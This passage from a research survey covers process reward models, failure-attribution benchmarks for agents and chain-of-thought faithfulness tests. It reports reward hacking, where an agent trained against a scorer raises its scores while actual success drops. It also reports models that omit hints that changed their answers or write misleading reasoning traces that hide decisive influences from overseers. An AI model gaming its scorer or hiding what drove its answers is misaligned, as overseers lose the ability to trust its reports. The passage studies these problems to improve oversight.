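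The best PRM that Li and colleagues trained on tool use scored 78.6%, ahead of general models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 (75.1%) and GPT-5 (74.4%). This lead depends entirely on the pairs from BFCL, which supplied part of the PRM's training data. The PRM got 86.4% of those pairs right, while the two general models scored below 50%. Scores below chance are odd for strong models, particularly since both had helped to vet the pairs. The BFCL labels may follow conventions that a judge has to learn. In one pair, for example, the wrong action copies files by giving their full paths, but the tool only accepts files in the current folder. Without BFCL, the general models average about 85% and the trained PRM 76%. The mathematics models stay between 50% and 56%, so the finding that they don't transfer holds with or without BFCL.

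A PRM trained for the right domain can also fail to help. *SWE-Shepherd* (2026) reports a test on 100 real software issues, in which a coding agent fixed 57 by itself and 51 when a PRM trained for coding agents helped choose its actions. The guided agent took fewer steps (12.2 on average, against 15.2), but each task cost nearly twice as much. The six-issue difference could easily be chance, but the test gives no sign that choosing the action that looked best at each step helped the agent fix more issues.

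### Which step caused the failure?

Developers debugging an agent often only need to find where a failed run went wrong, a task researchers call failure attribution. For *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal et al., 2025), four people with software debugging experience marked 841 errors in 148 runs from GAIA and SWE-bench. A model then had to find every error and name its type. The best model at the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got both right for 18% of errors on GAIA and 5% on SWE-bench. It found the right location for 55% and 24%, so much of the difficulty was in naming the type. The logs were also long, averaging over 600,000 tokens for SWE-bench, and three of the eight models couldn't process them whole.

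This is still hard for newer models. In *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,140 failed runs from five sources and looked for the root cause of each, meaning the earliest decisive error that was never repaired. In one travel-planning run, an agent recorded nightly hotel prices as totals for two nights. A later check corrected the food and activity budget but not the hotel total. The root cause occurs a median of 48 steps before the end of the run, which leaves many later steps to distract a judge.

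Five existing methods, all using the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, found the exact faulty step in 3% to 13% of runs. The same methods scored 30% to 36% on Who&When, an older benchmark of 184 shorter failed runs, though the two benchmarks differ in more than length. A new method from Zhang and colleagues reached 24.1%. It retrieves the suspicious steps, adds the instruction the agent was following at the time, and checks whether the error was already in that instruction. With stronger models, it reached up to 31.5% on a sample of 200 runs.

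The method that traces dependencies between decisions, tool outputs and messages did worst, at 2.8%. It scored between 14% and 18% with three stronger models, so the weakness may lie partly in how well a small model can identify the links. But the new method, which follows only the links from an instruction to the agent that carried it out, beat dependency tracing with every model tested. On long logs, a few links recorded in the log may be more useful than a complete graph that a model has to infer.

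Human annotators also often disagree about which step to choose, which affects how to interpret all of these scores. In *LongRCA Bench*, two annotators examining the same run chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and their choices were more than 20 steps apart in 38.1% of cases. The final labels are more reliable than these initial choices because two experts reviewed the disagreements and the researchers discarded runs that remained ambiguous. But a judge that names a different step from the label may still be making a reasonable choice, as the annotators did when they disagreed.

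Agreement is higher in some other datasets. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.64 for the step at fault and 0.72 for the component at fault, before the annotators discussed their differences. Fixed conventions can also make answers more consistent, though not necessarily more accurate. For example, *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) instructs its judge to prefer the earliest of several similar candidates, but warns that exploration in the first three steps is often normal.

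Asking a coarser question also helps. *Verifying the Verifiers* sorts failures in software tasks by the kind of cause, such as a mistake by the agent or a defect in the task itself, without asking which step went wrong. Human labelers agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.929, and a model that could run the code and its tests reached 0.833 against the human labels. Weaker models tended to attribute the agent's mistakes to the task. The kind of cause may be all an overseer needs to decide which failures to examine more closely.

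### Planted faults and what judges learn from them

Planting a fault in a run avoids human disagreement about which step was faulty. *Who&When Pro* replays the start of a successful run exactly, injects a fault at a chosen step and lets the run continue. This has produced 12,326 failures whose faulty step is known. But a planted fault can be recognisable for reasons unrelated to the error itself.

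Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple word-counting classifier that reads each step in isolation. For an agent that plays a text-based household game, it identified the planted fault in all 311 runs, compared with 58.8% for GPT-4.1, which read the whole run. For a second agent, it succeeded in 95.2% of 3,276 runs. One of the faults in the game was a claim that a book was ready to be put away, when an earlier step had found that the book wasn't there. The classifier identified this fault from the wording of one step, although a person would need to read both steps to see the problem.

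The game runs contained an even simpler clue. The agent's log contained no reasoning after the planted fault, so the last step with any reasoning was the faulty one in 310 of the 311 runs. Xu and Gao trained two small models on these labels, and both scored at least 99.7%. When the researchers filled in the missing reasoning, the smaller model's score fell by about 98 points and the larger one's by between 31 and 36, so the original scores had overstated how well the models could find faults. The same change lowered the scores of general models without this training by at most 9 points.

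A benchmark that mixes planted and natural failures can still give misleading scores. On AFTraj, whose main test has 108 planted and 55 natural failures, a word-counting classifier and GPT-4.1 each found the first faulty turn in 50.3% of runs. The classifier did better on the planted failures (65.7% against 48.1%) but far worse on the natural ones (20.0% against 54.5%), so they tied only because of the proportion of planted to natural failures. The type of task may explain part of the difference between planted and natural results, because all the coding failures were planted and most of the tool-use failures were natural.

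The scoring rule can be just as misleading. Aegis tests whether a model can identify which agents in a group made mistakes, and it gives partial credit. Blaming every agent scored 49.2%, almost the same as GPT-4.1's 50.0%. When Xu and Gao counted only exactly right answers, blaming every agent scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%.

Training on planted faults can still produce a judge that works on natural ones. *AgenTracer* gets its labels from planted faults and from replaying failed runs with one step changed. An eight-billion-parameter model trained on these labels beat much larger models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, by up to 18% on Who&When, whose failures were not planted.

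## How can step rewards for agents be trained without human labels?

Human step labels are too expensive to collect for every kind of agent work, so most developers derive step rewards from cheaper sources, such as the results of repeated runs or a program that can solve the task.

Papers on these rewards usually use them to train an agent and then report how often it succeeds. A higher success rate is good evidence that the agent has become more capable, but weak evidence that the scorer is usable for oversight. As with rollouts, training can average out a scorer's errors, while an overseer judging a single run can't. If a scorer prefers the better of two actions 55% of the time, an overseer who follows it will be wrong almost half the time, but an agent that learns from many thousands of such comparisons can still improve a lot.

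Researchers can test the scorer by comparing its scores with known labels. They can also keep the agent fixed and let the scorer choose among the agent's proposals, so that any gain comes from the scorer's choices.

| Source of the step reward | What it needs | Test of the scorer itself |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated play | A score at the end of each run | Choosing for a fixed agent |
| An expert's runs | Demonstrations | Choosing for a fixed agent |
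| Changes in the estimated chance of success | A score at the end of each run | Choosing for a fixed agent |
| Preferences between runs | A ranking of whole runs | None |
| Written principles | A judge model and known answers | Comparison with step labels |
| Invented failures | Successful runs and a strong model to alter them | Choosing for a fixed agent |
| Puzzle solvers | A program that solves the task | Not needed, as the solver is reliable |
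| A teacher's choice of tools | A teacher's runs and known answers | None |

### Playing the same game many times

ALFWorld is a text game set in a simulated household. The agent gets a goal, such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet, and up to 30 commands to achieve it. Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, used the game to adapt the rollout estimate to agents. *Math-Shepherd* restarts a solution from each step, but Choudhury's method, AgentPRM, only ever restarts the whole game. The agent plays each game several times, and a program collects every run that took action $a$ in state $s$. The label for that action is the average return of those runs:

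$$\hat{Q}(s,a)=\frac{1}{|G(s,a)|}\sum_{\tau\in G(s,a)}\ \sum_{k=t}^{T-1}\gamma^{\,k-t}\,r_k$$

Here $G(s,a)$ is the set of runs and $r_k$ is the reward at step k, which is zero until the game ends. The discount $\gamma$ can make a quick success worth more than a slow one. With no discount, an action that led to success in three of four runs scores 0.75.

This avoids saving and restoring the environment in the middle of a run, but each average often covers few runs. A state includes everything that has happened so far, so two runs share a state only if they have been identical up to that point. Choudhury notes that few states recur. The label for a state that doesn't recur is the result of a single run.

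A scorer learns to predict these labels, and the agent then trains to get high scores without moving too far from its previous version. Choudhury repeated this cycle three times with a three-billion-parameter Llama model. The model's success rate on 134 unfamiliar games rose from 64.9% to 73.9%, then 85.8%, and then 88.1%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much stronger model that had no training on the game, solved 76.1%.

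Choudhury also kept the agent fixed and had the scorer pick the best of 16 proposals at every turn. The starting agent improved from 64.9% to 67.9%, a gain of only four games. With the same scorer, the agent from the next round improved from 73.9% to 84.3%. The scorer can evidently pick out better actions, but how much that helps depends on what the agent proposes.

Another experiment shows that the trained agent's success rate is a poor measure of the scorer, because it can rise even when the scorer hasn't improved. Choudhury kept the starting agent and the scorer the same and changed only how the agent explored during the first round. The agent's success rate was 73.9% with ordinary training, 82% when half of the practice states came from an expert's runs, and 84% when a prompt told the agent to try different strategies.

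The scorer also became misleading when the agent trained against it for too long. With a scorer trained on 10,000 runs, success fell from 82% to 70% after 400 training steps, while the scores kept rising. Choudhury tried to detect the problem by training several scorers on different parts of the data, but all their scores rose too. The decline can be detected in ALFWorld by counting solved games, but in work without such a count, an overseer who relied on the scorer would have seen steady improvement.

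### Learning from an expert's runs

Choudhury's other method, InversePRM, does without a score at the end of the run. It uses demonstrations, in this case 10,000 runs by a larger agent that solved 91% of the games. A classifier learns to tell the expert's moves from the agent's own. If action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$, where the agent would next choose $a'$, the estimated probability that the move came from the expert is

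$$p=\sigma\big(Q(s,a)-\gamma\,Q(s',a')\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. $Q$ is the total reward from a move onwards, so subtracting its value at the next move leaves the reward for that one move. After training, $Q$ serves as the step score.

The agent trained with InversePRM solved 82.8% of the games after one round and 86.6% after two. An agent trained to copy the same demonstrations solved 63.4%. Choudhury attributes the difference to InversePRM letting the agent practise recovering when it strays from the expert's path, whereas an agent that only copies the expert has trouble once it strays.

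The scorer has a weakness as an oversight tool because it treats every move in the agent's own runs as a negative example, including the sound ones. The labels roughly cancel out where the expert and the agent behave alike, but a good move that the expert never makes counts against the agent. In open-ended work, where there are many good moves, the scorer would partly measure how closely the agent conforms to the expert. With the starting agent held fixed, choosing by this score raised success only from 64.9% to 69.0%.

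### Promise and progress

Xi and colleagues also call their method AgentPRM. Their scorer has to predict the chance of success after each action, which they call promise, and how much the action changed that chance, which they call progress. If $M_t$ is the score at step t and $\hat{Q}_t$ is its label, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\tfrac{1}{2}\big(M_t-\hat{Q}_t\big)^2+\beta\,\Big[\big(M_t-M_{t-1}\big)-\big(\hat{Q}_t-\hat{Q}_{t-1}\big)\Big]^2$$

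Suppose the labels of two successive steps are 0.5 and 0.6. Scorer A gives 0.6 and 0.7, and scorer B gives 0.6 and 0.5. Both are off by 0.1 at each step, so the first term is the same for both. But scorer B rates a helpful action as a setback, and the second term penalises that.

The labels don't need extra rollouts. Xi and colleagues sample 16 complete runs per task and compute

$$\hat{Q}_t=M_{t-1}+\sum_{k\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^k\,\delta_{t+k},\qquad \delta_t=r_t+\gamma M_t-M_{t-1}$$

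Each $\delta$ is the change in the scorer's estimate, plus any reward. A step's label is the previous estimate plus later changes, with less weight on distant ones. The last step's label is the actual result. The scorer therefore learns partly from its own predictions, which takes less compute than sampling but can introduce its errors into the labels.

Most of their tests kept the agent fixed. In the largest search, a three-billion-parameter Qwen model expanded partial runs and the scorer selected which ones to keep. The table gives results as percentages for the simulated shop (WebShop), the grid world (BabyAI) and the crafting game (TextCraft), each with 90 to 100 tasks.

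| Scorer | WebShop | BabyAI | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on whole runs | 57.0 | 83.7 | 43.3 |
| Trained with each run's result copied to its steps | 54.5 | 89.1 | 44.3 |
| AgentPRM | 76.0 | 89.8 | 56.7 |

The gains in the shop and the crafting game are good evidence of a better scorer. When Xi and colleagues used rollout labels instead, the same search reached 70.5% in the shop and 88.3% in the grid world, but sampling the training data took 1.9 and 2.8 times as many tokens, respectively. The main advantage over rollouts is therefore that sampling the training data takes fewer tokens.

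The search relies on predictable environments, which Xi and colleagues assume. Choudhury considers this kind of search impractical for agents because nobody can list the future states. Choosing among proposals before acting avoids this problem but gives the scorer less information.

### Preferences between whole runs

Sometimes it is easier to say which of two runs went better than to give either one a score. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Online Process Reward Leanning for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, turn such preferences into step rewards. Their scorer is itself a language model that assigns a probability to each action. The reward compares that probability with the one from the agent's previous version:

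$$r_t=\beta\,\log\frac{\pi_\phi(a_t\mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid h_t)}$$

Here $h_t$ is the history so far, $\pi_\phi$ is the scorer and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the previous agent. An action that the scorer finds twice as likely as the previous agent did earns $0.05\ln 2$, or about 0.035, at the setting the researchers used. Adding up the rewards in a run gives a score for the whole run, and training pushes the preferred run $\tau^+$ above the other run $\tau^-$:

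$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\Big(\sum_{t\in\tau^+}r_t-\sum_{t\in\tau^-}r_t\Big)$$

No one labels individual actions. Actions become more probable if they recur in preferred runs and less probable if they appear in the others. The agent then trains on these step rewards combined with the outcome reward, while the scorer keeps learning from the agent's latest runs.

With this method, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen agent reached 86.5% in WebShop. The same training algorithm without step rewards reached 77.4%, and the best alternative reached 84.1%. In VisualSokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, the agent reached 91.7%, compared with 86.3% for the best alternative.

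The most open-ended test was SOTOPIA, a role-playing simulation in which agents with private goals talk to each other. GPT-4o rates each agent from 0 to 10 on how well it achieves its goal. On hard scenarios, step rewards raised a Llama agent's score from 7.92 to 8.06 when it talked to a copy of itself and from 6.68 to 7.16 when it talked to GPT-4o. These are gains of 0.14 and 0.48 points, or about 2% and 7%, though Liu and colleagues describe them as gains of 14% and 48%. Training also used ratings of goal completion to decide which conversations were better, so the agent may partly have learned what earns a high rating.

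These experiments don't test whether the scorer can judge steps. The formula also makes the scorer unsuitable as a stand-alone judge, because it measures the change in preference from the previous agent to the scorer. If both give a disastrous action a probability of 0.9, the action gets a reward of zero, the same as a harmless action on which they agree.

### Written principles for search

A search agent's final answer may be easy to check even when its queries aren't. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reward Normalization for Process-Supervised Non-Verifiable Agentic Tasks*, had a model judge each search step against written principles such as correctness and relevance. The judge selects the principles that apply and awards points for each. The step's score $\hat{r}_t$ is the share of available points it earns. They then combine this with the outcome reward $r_o$, which is 1 if the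 final answer exactly matches the known one and 0 otherwise:

$$r_t=\hat{r}_t+r_o-1$$

A step that the judge scores six out of ten gets a reward of 0.6 in a successful run and −0.4 in a failed one. As with Posterior GRPO for code, no step in a failed run can earn a positive reward. A perfect query in a failed run gets zero, the same as a worthless query in a successful one. This rule may suit training, but an overseer who wanted to know which query was bad would have to use the judge's original score.

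A three-billion-parameter Qwen agent trained with this method answered 37.5% of questions correctly on average over seven datasets. The best method that rewarded only outcomes reached 32.7%. Using an untrained Qwen3-8B as the judge gave 32.9%, so training the judge seems to have mattered.

Xu and colleagues also tested the judge directly on about 2,000 labelled examples. It was right on 61.3% of them, compared with 59.0% for the untrained Qwen3-8B. The difference is close to what chance could produce, and 61% would be poor accuracy for a tool used for oversight. The trained judge helped more partly because it almost always returned a score in the required format, while the untrained models did so only about 70% to 90% of the time. Removing the combining rule lowered average accuracy on three of the datasets from 49.1% to 38.4%.

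By the end of training, the agent also usually made one search per question, so the experiment barely tests whether the judge can assess long sequences of steps. The method still required some human labour, since people reviewed the judge's training data after GPT-5 had filtered it.

### Failures invented by a model

*Think Twice, Act Once* (Singhi, Bialas and colleagues, 2026) trains a checker for agents that act in simulated homes. The agents receive camera images and choose high-level actions such as picking up an apple. Existing datasets contain almost no failures, so the researchers had OpenAI's o3 write a failed version of each successful run. In one, the agent tries to pick up a tennis racket before finding it. The researchers also had o3 explain why each action was right or wrong, then trained the checker, a three-billion-parameter Qwen model, to write such explanations and end each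 with a verdict.

When the checker is in use, the agent proposes N actions at each step. The checker judges each one M times, and the program averages the verdicts:

$$\text{score}(a_n)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}v_{n,m}$$

A verdict $v_{n,m}$ is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". After five verdicts on each of 16 actions, the agent carries out the action with the highest score.

The agent doesn't change, so this is a fairly clean test of the checker. On the LangR benchmark, the agent completed 65% of tasks alone, 64% with an untrained copy of the same model as checker, and 71% with the trained checker. On EB-ALFRED, it completed 44%, 44% and 49% in the same three setups. Sampling more actions therefore doesn't explain the gain on its own. The checker also can't have succeeded just by recognising how o3 writes mistakes, the danger that Xu and Gao found with planted faults, because at test time it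 judged actions that the agent had proposed.

The trained checker also helped much larger models that it had never been paired with. On EB-ALFRED, it raised a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model from 30% to 38% and the 38-billion-parameter InternVL from 24% to 35%. Both were weaker on these tasks than a three-billion-parameter agent trained on the same demonstrations, which scored 44% without any checker. This is still useful oversight, but it is better described as a specialist model correcting general-purpose ones than as a small model supervising stronger ones.

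The checker depends heavily on the agent's account of what it sees. Singhi and colleagues trained a checker on text alone, without the camera image, and it did as well as the full checker on LangR (71%) and almost as well on EB-ALFRED (47.5%). They suggest that the agent's reasoning describes the scene well enough. If so, a false description could mislead the checker, and the benchmarks would seldom reveal it. On the EB-ALFRED tasks that identify objects by their appearance, success fell from 48% to 41% with the full checker, though there are only 50 such tasks.

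### Rewarding every move with a perfect checker

All these methods use imperfect scores. With puzzles, researchers can remove that problem and ask whether perfect step rewards teach an agent anything that it can use elsewhere. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning*, did this with programs that solve Sokoban, Sudoku and Minesweeper. At each position, the solver produces a set of preferred moves $\mathcal{A}_{\mathcal{O}}(s)$, and the reward is

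$$r(s,a)=\begin{cases}+1 & a\in\mathcal{A}_{\mathcal{O}}(s)\\ 0 & a\text{ is legal but not preferred}\\ -1 & a\text{ is invalid}\end{cases}$$

In Sokoban, the solver searches for the shortest solutions and marks every move that begins one as preferred. In Sudoku, the preferred moves are correct digits in cells where only one digit is possible or, if there are no such cells, in the cells with the fewest options. Other correct digits earn zero, and wrong ones count as invalid. In Minesweeper, the solver lists every arrangement of mines that fits the visible numbers. If a cell contains a mine in two of eight arrangements, its risk is 25%. The preferred moves are opening cells that are certainly safe and flagging cells that certainly contain mines. If there are none, the preferred move is the least risky guess.

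The Minesweeper rule rewards a sensible guess even when it hits a mine, which an outcome reward can't do. But even a perfect solver can still give an uninformative score. In Sokoban, a harmless detour and a push that makes the puzzle unsolvable both earn zero because both are legal moves outside the preferred set, even though the difference would matter a great deal to an overseer.

During training, the model proposes four moves at each position. Each move's score is compared with the average of the four, and play continues with one of the best. The table gives the percentage of puzzles a four-billion-parameter Qwen model solved after each kind of training.

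| Training reward | Sokoban | Sudoku | Minesweeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Rollout estimates | 6.8 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| Outcome only | 12.2 | 29.0 | 4.2 |
| Solver's marks on each move | 28.4 | 80.6 | 32.6 |

The solver's marks clearly helped, although the methods didn't use equal amounts of computation. Rollout estimates did worse than outcome rewards on every puzzle, perhaps because three continuations per position give little information when the model almost never finishes a puzzle.

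Yuan and colleagues also deliberately made the checker less accurate by swapping the labels of preferred and other legal Sokoban moves. The trained agent solved 14.6% of puzzles when the labels were swapped 20% of the time and 16.8% when they were swapped 40% of the time, compared with 12.2% with outcome rewards. The checker with 40% swaps would be too inaccurate for an overseer to accept, but it was still useful for training.

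### What carried over from the puzzles

To test whether the puzzle games taught general skills, Yuan and colleagues started again from a Qwen model without instruction training and compared four versions. One received no further training. Another trained only on mathematics, to show how much mathematics contributes by itself. The other two also trained on the three games, one with outcome rewards and one with the solvers' step rewards, so comparing them separates the effect of the step rewards from the effect of playing. The researchers tested all four versions on seven reasoning benchmarks and on two agent tasks that none had trained on.

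| Training | Reasoning average | ALFWorld success | WebShop score | WebShop success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.5 | 1.3 | 8.3 | 0.9 |
| Mathematics | 49.3 | 11.6 | 21.8 | 0.5 |
| Mathematics and outcome-rewarded games | 51.3 | 11.0 | 32.8 | 0.6 |
| Mathematics and step-rewarded games | 52.8 | 16.1 | 42.0 | 1.3 |

Mathematics accounts for most of the improvement in reasoning. Playing the games added 2.0 points, and rewarding each move added another 1.4. The step rewards helped more on the agent tasks, adding 5.1 points in ALFWorld and 9.2 in WebShop's score, which gives partial credit. But all four versions bought exactly the right product only about 1% of the time. Agents trained directly on these tasks by Choudhury and by Liu and colleagues succeeded 88.1% of the time in ALFWorld and 86.5% in WebShop, though they started from different models.

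The smaller differences may not be reliable either, because Yuan and colleagues repeated the tests but not the training, and two training runs with the same rewards can produce somewhat different models. The games may also have left out an important part of agent work, which is keeping track of earlier events, since each prompt showed only the current board.

Whatever the true size of the effect, the training would give someone overseeing the shopping agent a slightly better agent but no new way to check it. The researchers remove the solvers before testing, and a Sokoban solver can't be used to evaluate a purchase.

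The same study tested step rewards on tau2-Bench, the customer-service benchmark, where no solver exists. A stronger model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, suggested three actions at each point, and the agent earned +1 for matching any of them. On airline tasks held out of training, success rose from 26.1% without training to 46.4% with step rewards, compared with 34.8% with outcome rewards. On retail tasks, it rose from 41.5% to 55.3%, compared with 43.4% with outcome rewards.

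This is closer to real agent work, but the stronger model could see the user's hidden scenario, the evaluation criteria and the reference solution, which an overseer wouldn't have. The researchers also trained the agent only on tasks that the stronger model had solved in all four attempts. In telecom support, which the agent hadn't trained on, its success rate was 22.5%, compared with 20.2% for the untrained model. But the share of tasks it solved in all three attempts was lower (4.4% against 7.0%), so there is little sign that its skill carried over to a new kind of customer problem.

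### Tool use learned from mathematics

Choi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *MENTOR*, trained small models to use tools on mathematics problems and then tested them with tools they hadn't seen. The reward compares each run with one by a teacher, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model:

$$R=w_cR_c+w_aR_a+w_vR_v$$

$R_c$ is 1 if the final answer matches the teacher's answer, which the researchers had checked. $R_a$ is 1 if the student used the same set of tools as the teacher, in any order, and $R_v$ is 1 if every call ran without an error. The weights $w$ set how much each part counts. This is process supervision in a loose sense, because the reward depends on how the student worked but doesn't score individual steps.

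The conditions are easy to check because they leave out most of what makes a tool call sensible. In one example, a student found the right answer after three calls, then "double-checked" a subtraction with the numbers swapped and eventually submitted a wrong answer. The swapped call ran without an error, so $R_v$ would not have penalised it. But a student that found a good solution with different tools would lose the credit for $R_a$.

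The table shows results on BFCL's function-calling tasks and on questions that require retrieving documents.

| Student | Test | Before training | Outcome only | MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | BFCL | 26.4 | 32.9 | 33.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Retrieval | 14.1 | 18.9 | 20.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | BFCL | 41.4 | 42.8 | 43.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | Retrieval | 31.8 | 34.8 | 35.4 |

Tool use learned on mathematics carried over to other tools, but outcome rewards alone, with no reward for the process, produced about 60% to 92% of the improvement across the four student models, including two smaller ones. Rewarding an exact match to the teacher's sequence of tool calls gave results close to those of outcome rewards.

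As with the puzzles, the student works alone after training, and the reward can't score a new run unless a teacher has already solved the same problem. To isolate the effect of the reward, Choi and colleagues left out web browsers and desktop software, where an agent can also fail because it misreads the screen or loses track of what it has done.

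## Do measures of faithful reasoning hold outside the tasks they were built on?

Faithfulness measures are meant to catch reasoning steps that are correct and earn a high reward but played no part in the model's answer. Nobody can directly observe the computation behind an answer, so every measure relies on indirect signs. Researchers developed most of these measures on short questions with one right answer, and the signs may not mean the same thing on other tasks.

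### What the tests do to a trace

Suppose a model has to work out how many pens there are in 12 boxes of 8, plus 5 loose ones. It writes "12 × 8 = 96", then "96 + 5 = 101", and answers 101.

A truncation test cuts the trace after the first step and makes the model answer immediately. If it already says 101, it didn't need the second step. A variant removes one step at a time and measures how much the probability of the answer $a^*$ changes. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, write the score for a trace of T steps as

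$$F=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\Big|P(a^*\mid \text{trace})-P(a^*\mid \text{trace without step } i)\Big|$$

If the model gives 101 a probability of 0.95 with the full trace, 0.90 without the first step and 0.55 without the second, the score is (0.05 + 0.40)/2, or 0.225. A higher score is supposed to mean a more faithful trace.

A corruption test changes a number in the reasoning trace, such as 96 to 86, and checks whether the answer changes to match, in this case to 91. An extreme version replaces the whole trace with three dots. In both versions, an unchanged answer counts as evidence that the trace is unfaithful.

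A hint test adds a line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is 111" to the prompt. If the model switches to 111 and its trace doesn't mention the professor, the test counts the trace as unfaithful.

An unlearning test changes the model instead of the text. Researchers train the model to forget one step, such as "12 × 8 = 96", and then ask the question again without a reasoning trace. If the answer changes, the step counts as faithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) point out in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that this works only where the model gives the same answer with and without its trace. The test therefore checks whether a step matches the model's stored knowledge, in cases where the model may not have needed to write anything. It can't test a fact that an agent has just read in a file, because that fact was never in the weights.

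Finally, another language model can read the trace and judge whether it looks like the real route to the answer.

Truncating or corrupting a model's reasoning trace may not show whether the model relied on it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that a model can often reach the same answer by several internal routes, so it may still give 12 as the square root of 144 after someone deletes "144 = 12 × 12". An edited trace may also be unlike anything the model would write, and a changed answer may then be only a reaction to the unfamiliar text. The resampling methods described earlier avoid this second problem because the model writes the replacements itself.

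Some unfaithful reasoning shows up without any tampering. Arcuschin et al. (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" Models sometimes answered yes to both and gave a coherent argument each time. At least one of the arguments must be wrong, but the contradiction doesn't show which one, or what caused the answers.

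### One hinted answer proves little

Hint tests seem more reliable because the researcher knows which hint was planted, but some randomness in models' answers makes individual cases hard to label.

Suppose a model picks answer B 30% of the time without a hint and 60% of the time with one. In 100 hinted runs it picks B 60 times, and about 30 of those could have happened anyway. If p is the rate without the hint and q the rate with it, the share of hinted answers that the hint must have caused is at least

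$$\frac{q-p}{q}=\frac{0.6-0.3}{0.6}=\frac{1}{2}$$

The hint could have mattered in anywhere from half to all of the model's B answers, and you can't tell from a single run whether it mattered in that one. A perfectly honest model that mentioned the hint only when it mattered might therefore mention it in only half of its B answers.

Researchers usually keep only the cases where the model gave a different answer without the hint. If each answer is a fresh random sample, some of these cases will still be switches that happened by chance. Suppose a model picks B 30% of the time without a hint and 60% of the time with a hint pointing to B. Out of 100 pairs of runs, one without the hint and one with it, about 42 would switch to B (70% × 60%). If neither run contained the hint, about 21 would still switch (70% × 30%).

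Angdembay and colleagues collected problems that a model first got wrong, then got right when given a hint towards the right answer, without mentioning the hint in its trace. When they asked again without the hint, the model solved 59% of these problems, so many of the answers attributed to the hint may not have depended on it.

Always taking the model's most likely next word removes the randomness, but an irrelevant sentence might then change a close decision as easily as a hint would. A better remedy is to hint at an answer the model would almost never give. If the hint raises the rate of that answer from 1% to 60%, it must account for at least 98% of the hinted answers.

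### Is leaving out the hint unfaithful?

Even when the hint changed the answer, researchers disagree about what its absence from the trace shows. Barez and colleagues cite a test in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Zaman and Srivastava object that a trace is a short summary of a very large computation and has to leave things out, so a trace that omits the hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful.

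The hint test reproduced the usual result with three small models on multiple-choice questions, labelling at least 80% of traces unfaithful in every setting. When those same traces were replaced with dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60%. With one of the models, at least half of the traces that the unlearning test could handle contained a step that passed it.

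Their most interesting experiment separates the hint's direct effect from the effect that passes through the trace. Let $x$ be the question, $x_h$ the question with the hint, and $c$ and $c_h$ the traces the model writes for each. If $p_h$ is the probability of the hinted answer, then, averaged over questions,

$$\text{direct}=p_h(x_h,c)-p_h(x,c),\qquad \text{indirect}=p_h(x,c_h)-p_h(x,c)$$

For example, a model might give the hinted answer a probability of 10% when it sees the plain question and the trace it wrote for that question. Adding the hint while keeping the same trace raises the probability to 25%, a direct effect of 15 points. Using the plain question with the trace the model wrote after seeing the hint raises it from 10% to 30%, an indirect effect of 20 points. Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect for all three small models with the professor hint, even though the traces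 never mentioned the professor.

So those traces did affect the models' answers. But a trace can have an indirect effect without accurately reporting how the model reached its answer. If a model settles on B because of the hint and then writes a persuasive false argument for B, anyone who reads the argument becomes more likely to choose B, including the model.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many traces per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k traces mentions the hint. For one model, this chance came close to 0.9 with 16 traces, which they take as a sign that a limited budget caused the omissions. This is weak evidence, because the chance of at least one mention can only rise with more attempts. A model that mentions the hint in 13% of its traces, independently each time, would score 0.89 with 16. Sampling more traces also doesn't give the model more room to write in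 each one. The model used to detect mentions of the hint was unreliable too. Only 36% of the mentions it flagged were real, and it found 31% of the real ones. The researchers got similar results when they repeated the dots and unlearning tests on traces with no hint words, but a false alarm in any one of 16 traces would raise the estimated chance of at least one mention.

Defenders of hint tests reasonably reply that a summary may leave out minor influences, but the hint in these cases changed the answer. Barez and colleagues say a faithful trace should disclose the critical causes of the answer, though not every internal computation. They accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but consider any notable amount of it dangerous. They also grant that a high disclosure rate wouldn't prove traces faithful, since their other steps might still be irrelevant to the answer.

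Zaman and Srivastava's own data support this side. When the researchers hid hints in metadata or in a pattern of black squares, their three small models hardly ever mentioned the hint, however many traces were sampled. Mentioning a metadata tag takes no more words than mentioning a professor, so lack of space is a poor explanation. Models seem to report some kinds of influence more readily than others.

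*Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, by Cornish and Rogers, reports a similar contrast on 445 logic puzzles. R1 acknowledged a strong harmful hint 94.6% of the time but helpful hints less than 2% of the time. This contrast is harder to interpret because a helpful hint presumably points to the right answer, which R1 may often have reached without it.

An overseer can't discover a decisive influence by reading a trace that omits it, whether the omission is called unfaithful or incomplete. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) offers a cleaner way to measure such omissions. The model ends its work with a line listing the outside information it says it relied on, and the researchers compare that list with the influence they measured. They count omitted influences, the only error a hint test detects, separately from listed information that had no influence.

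### Tasks that reveal the computation

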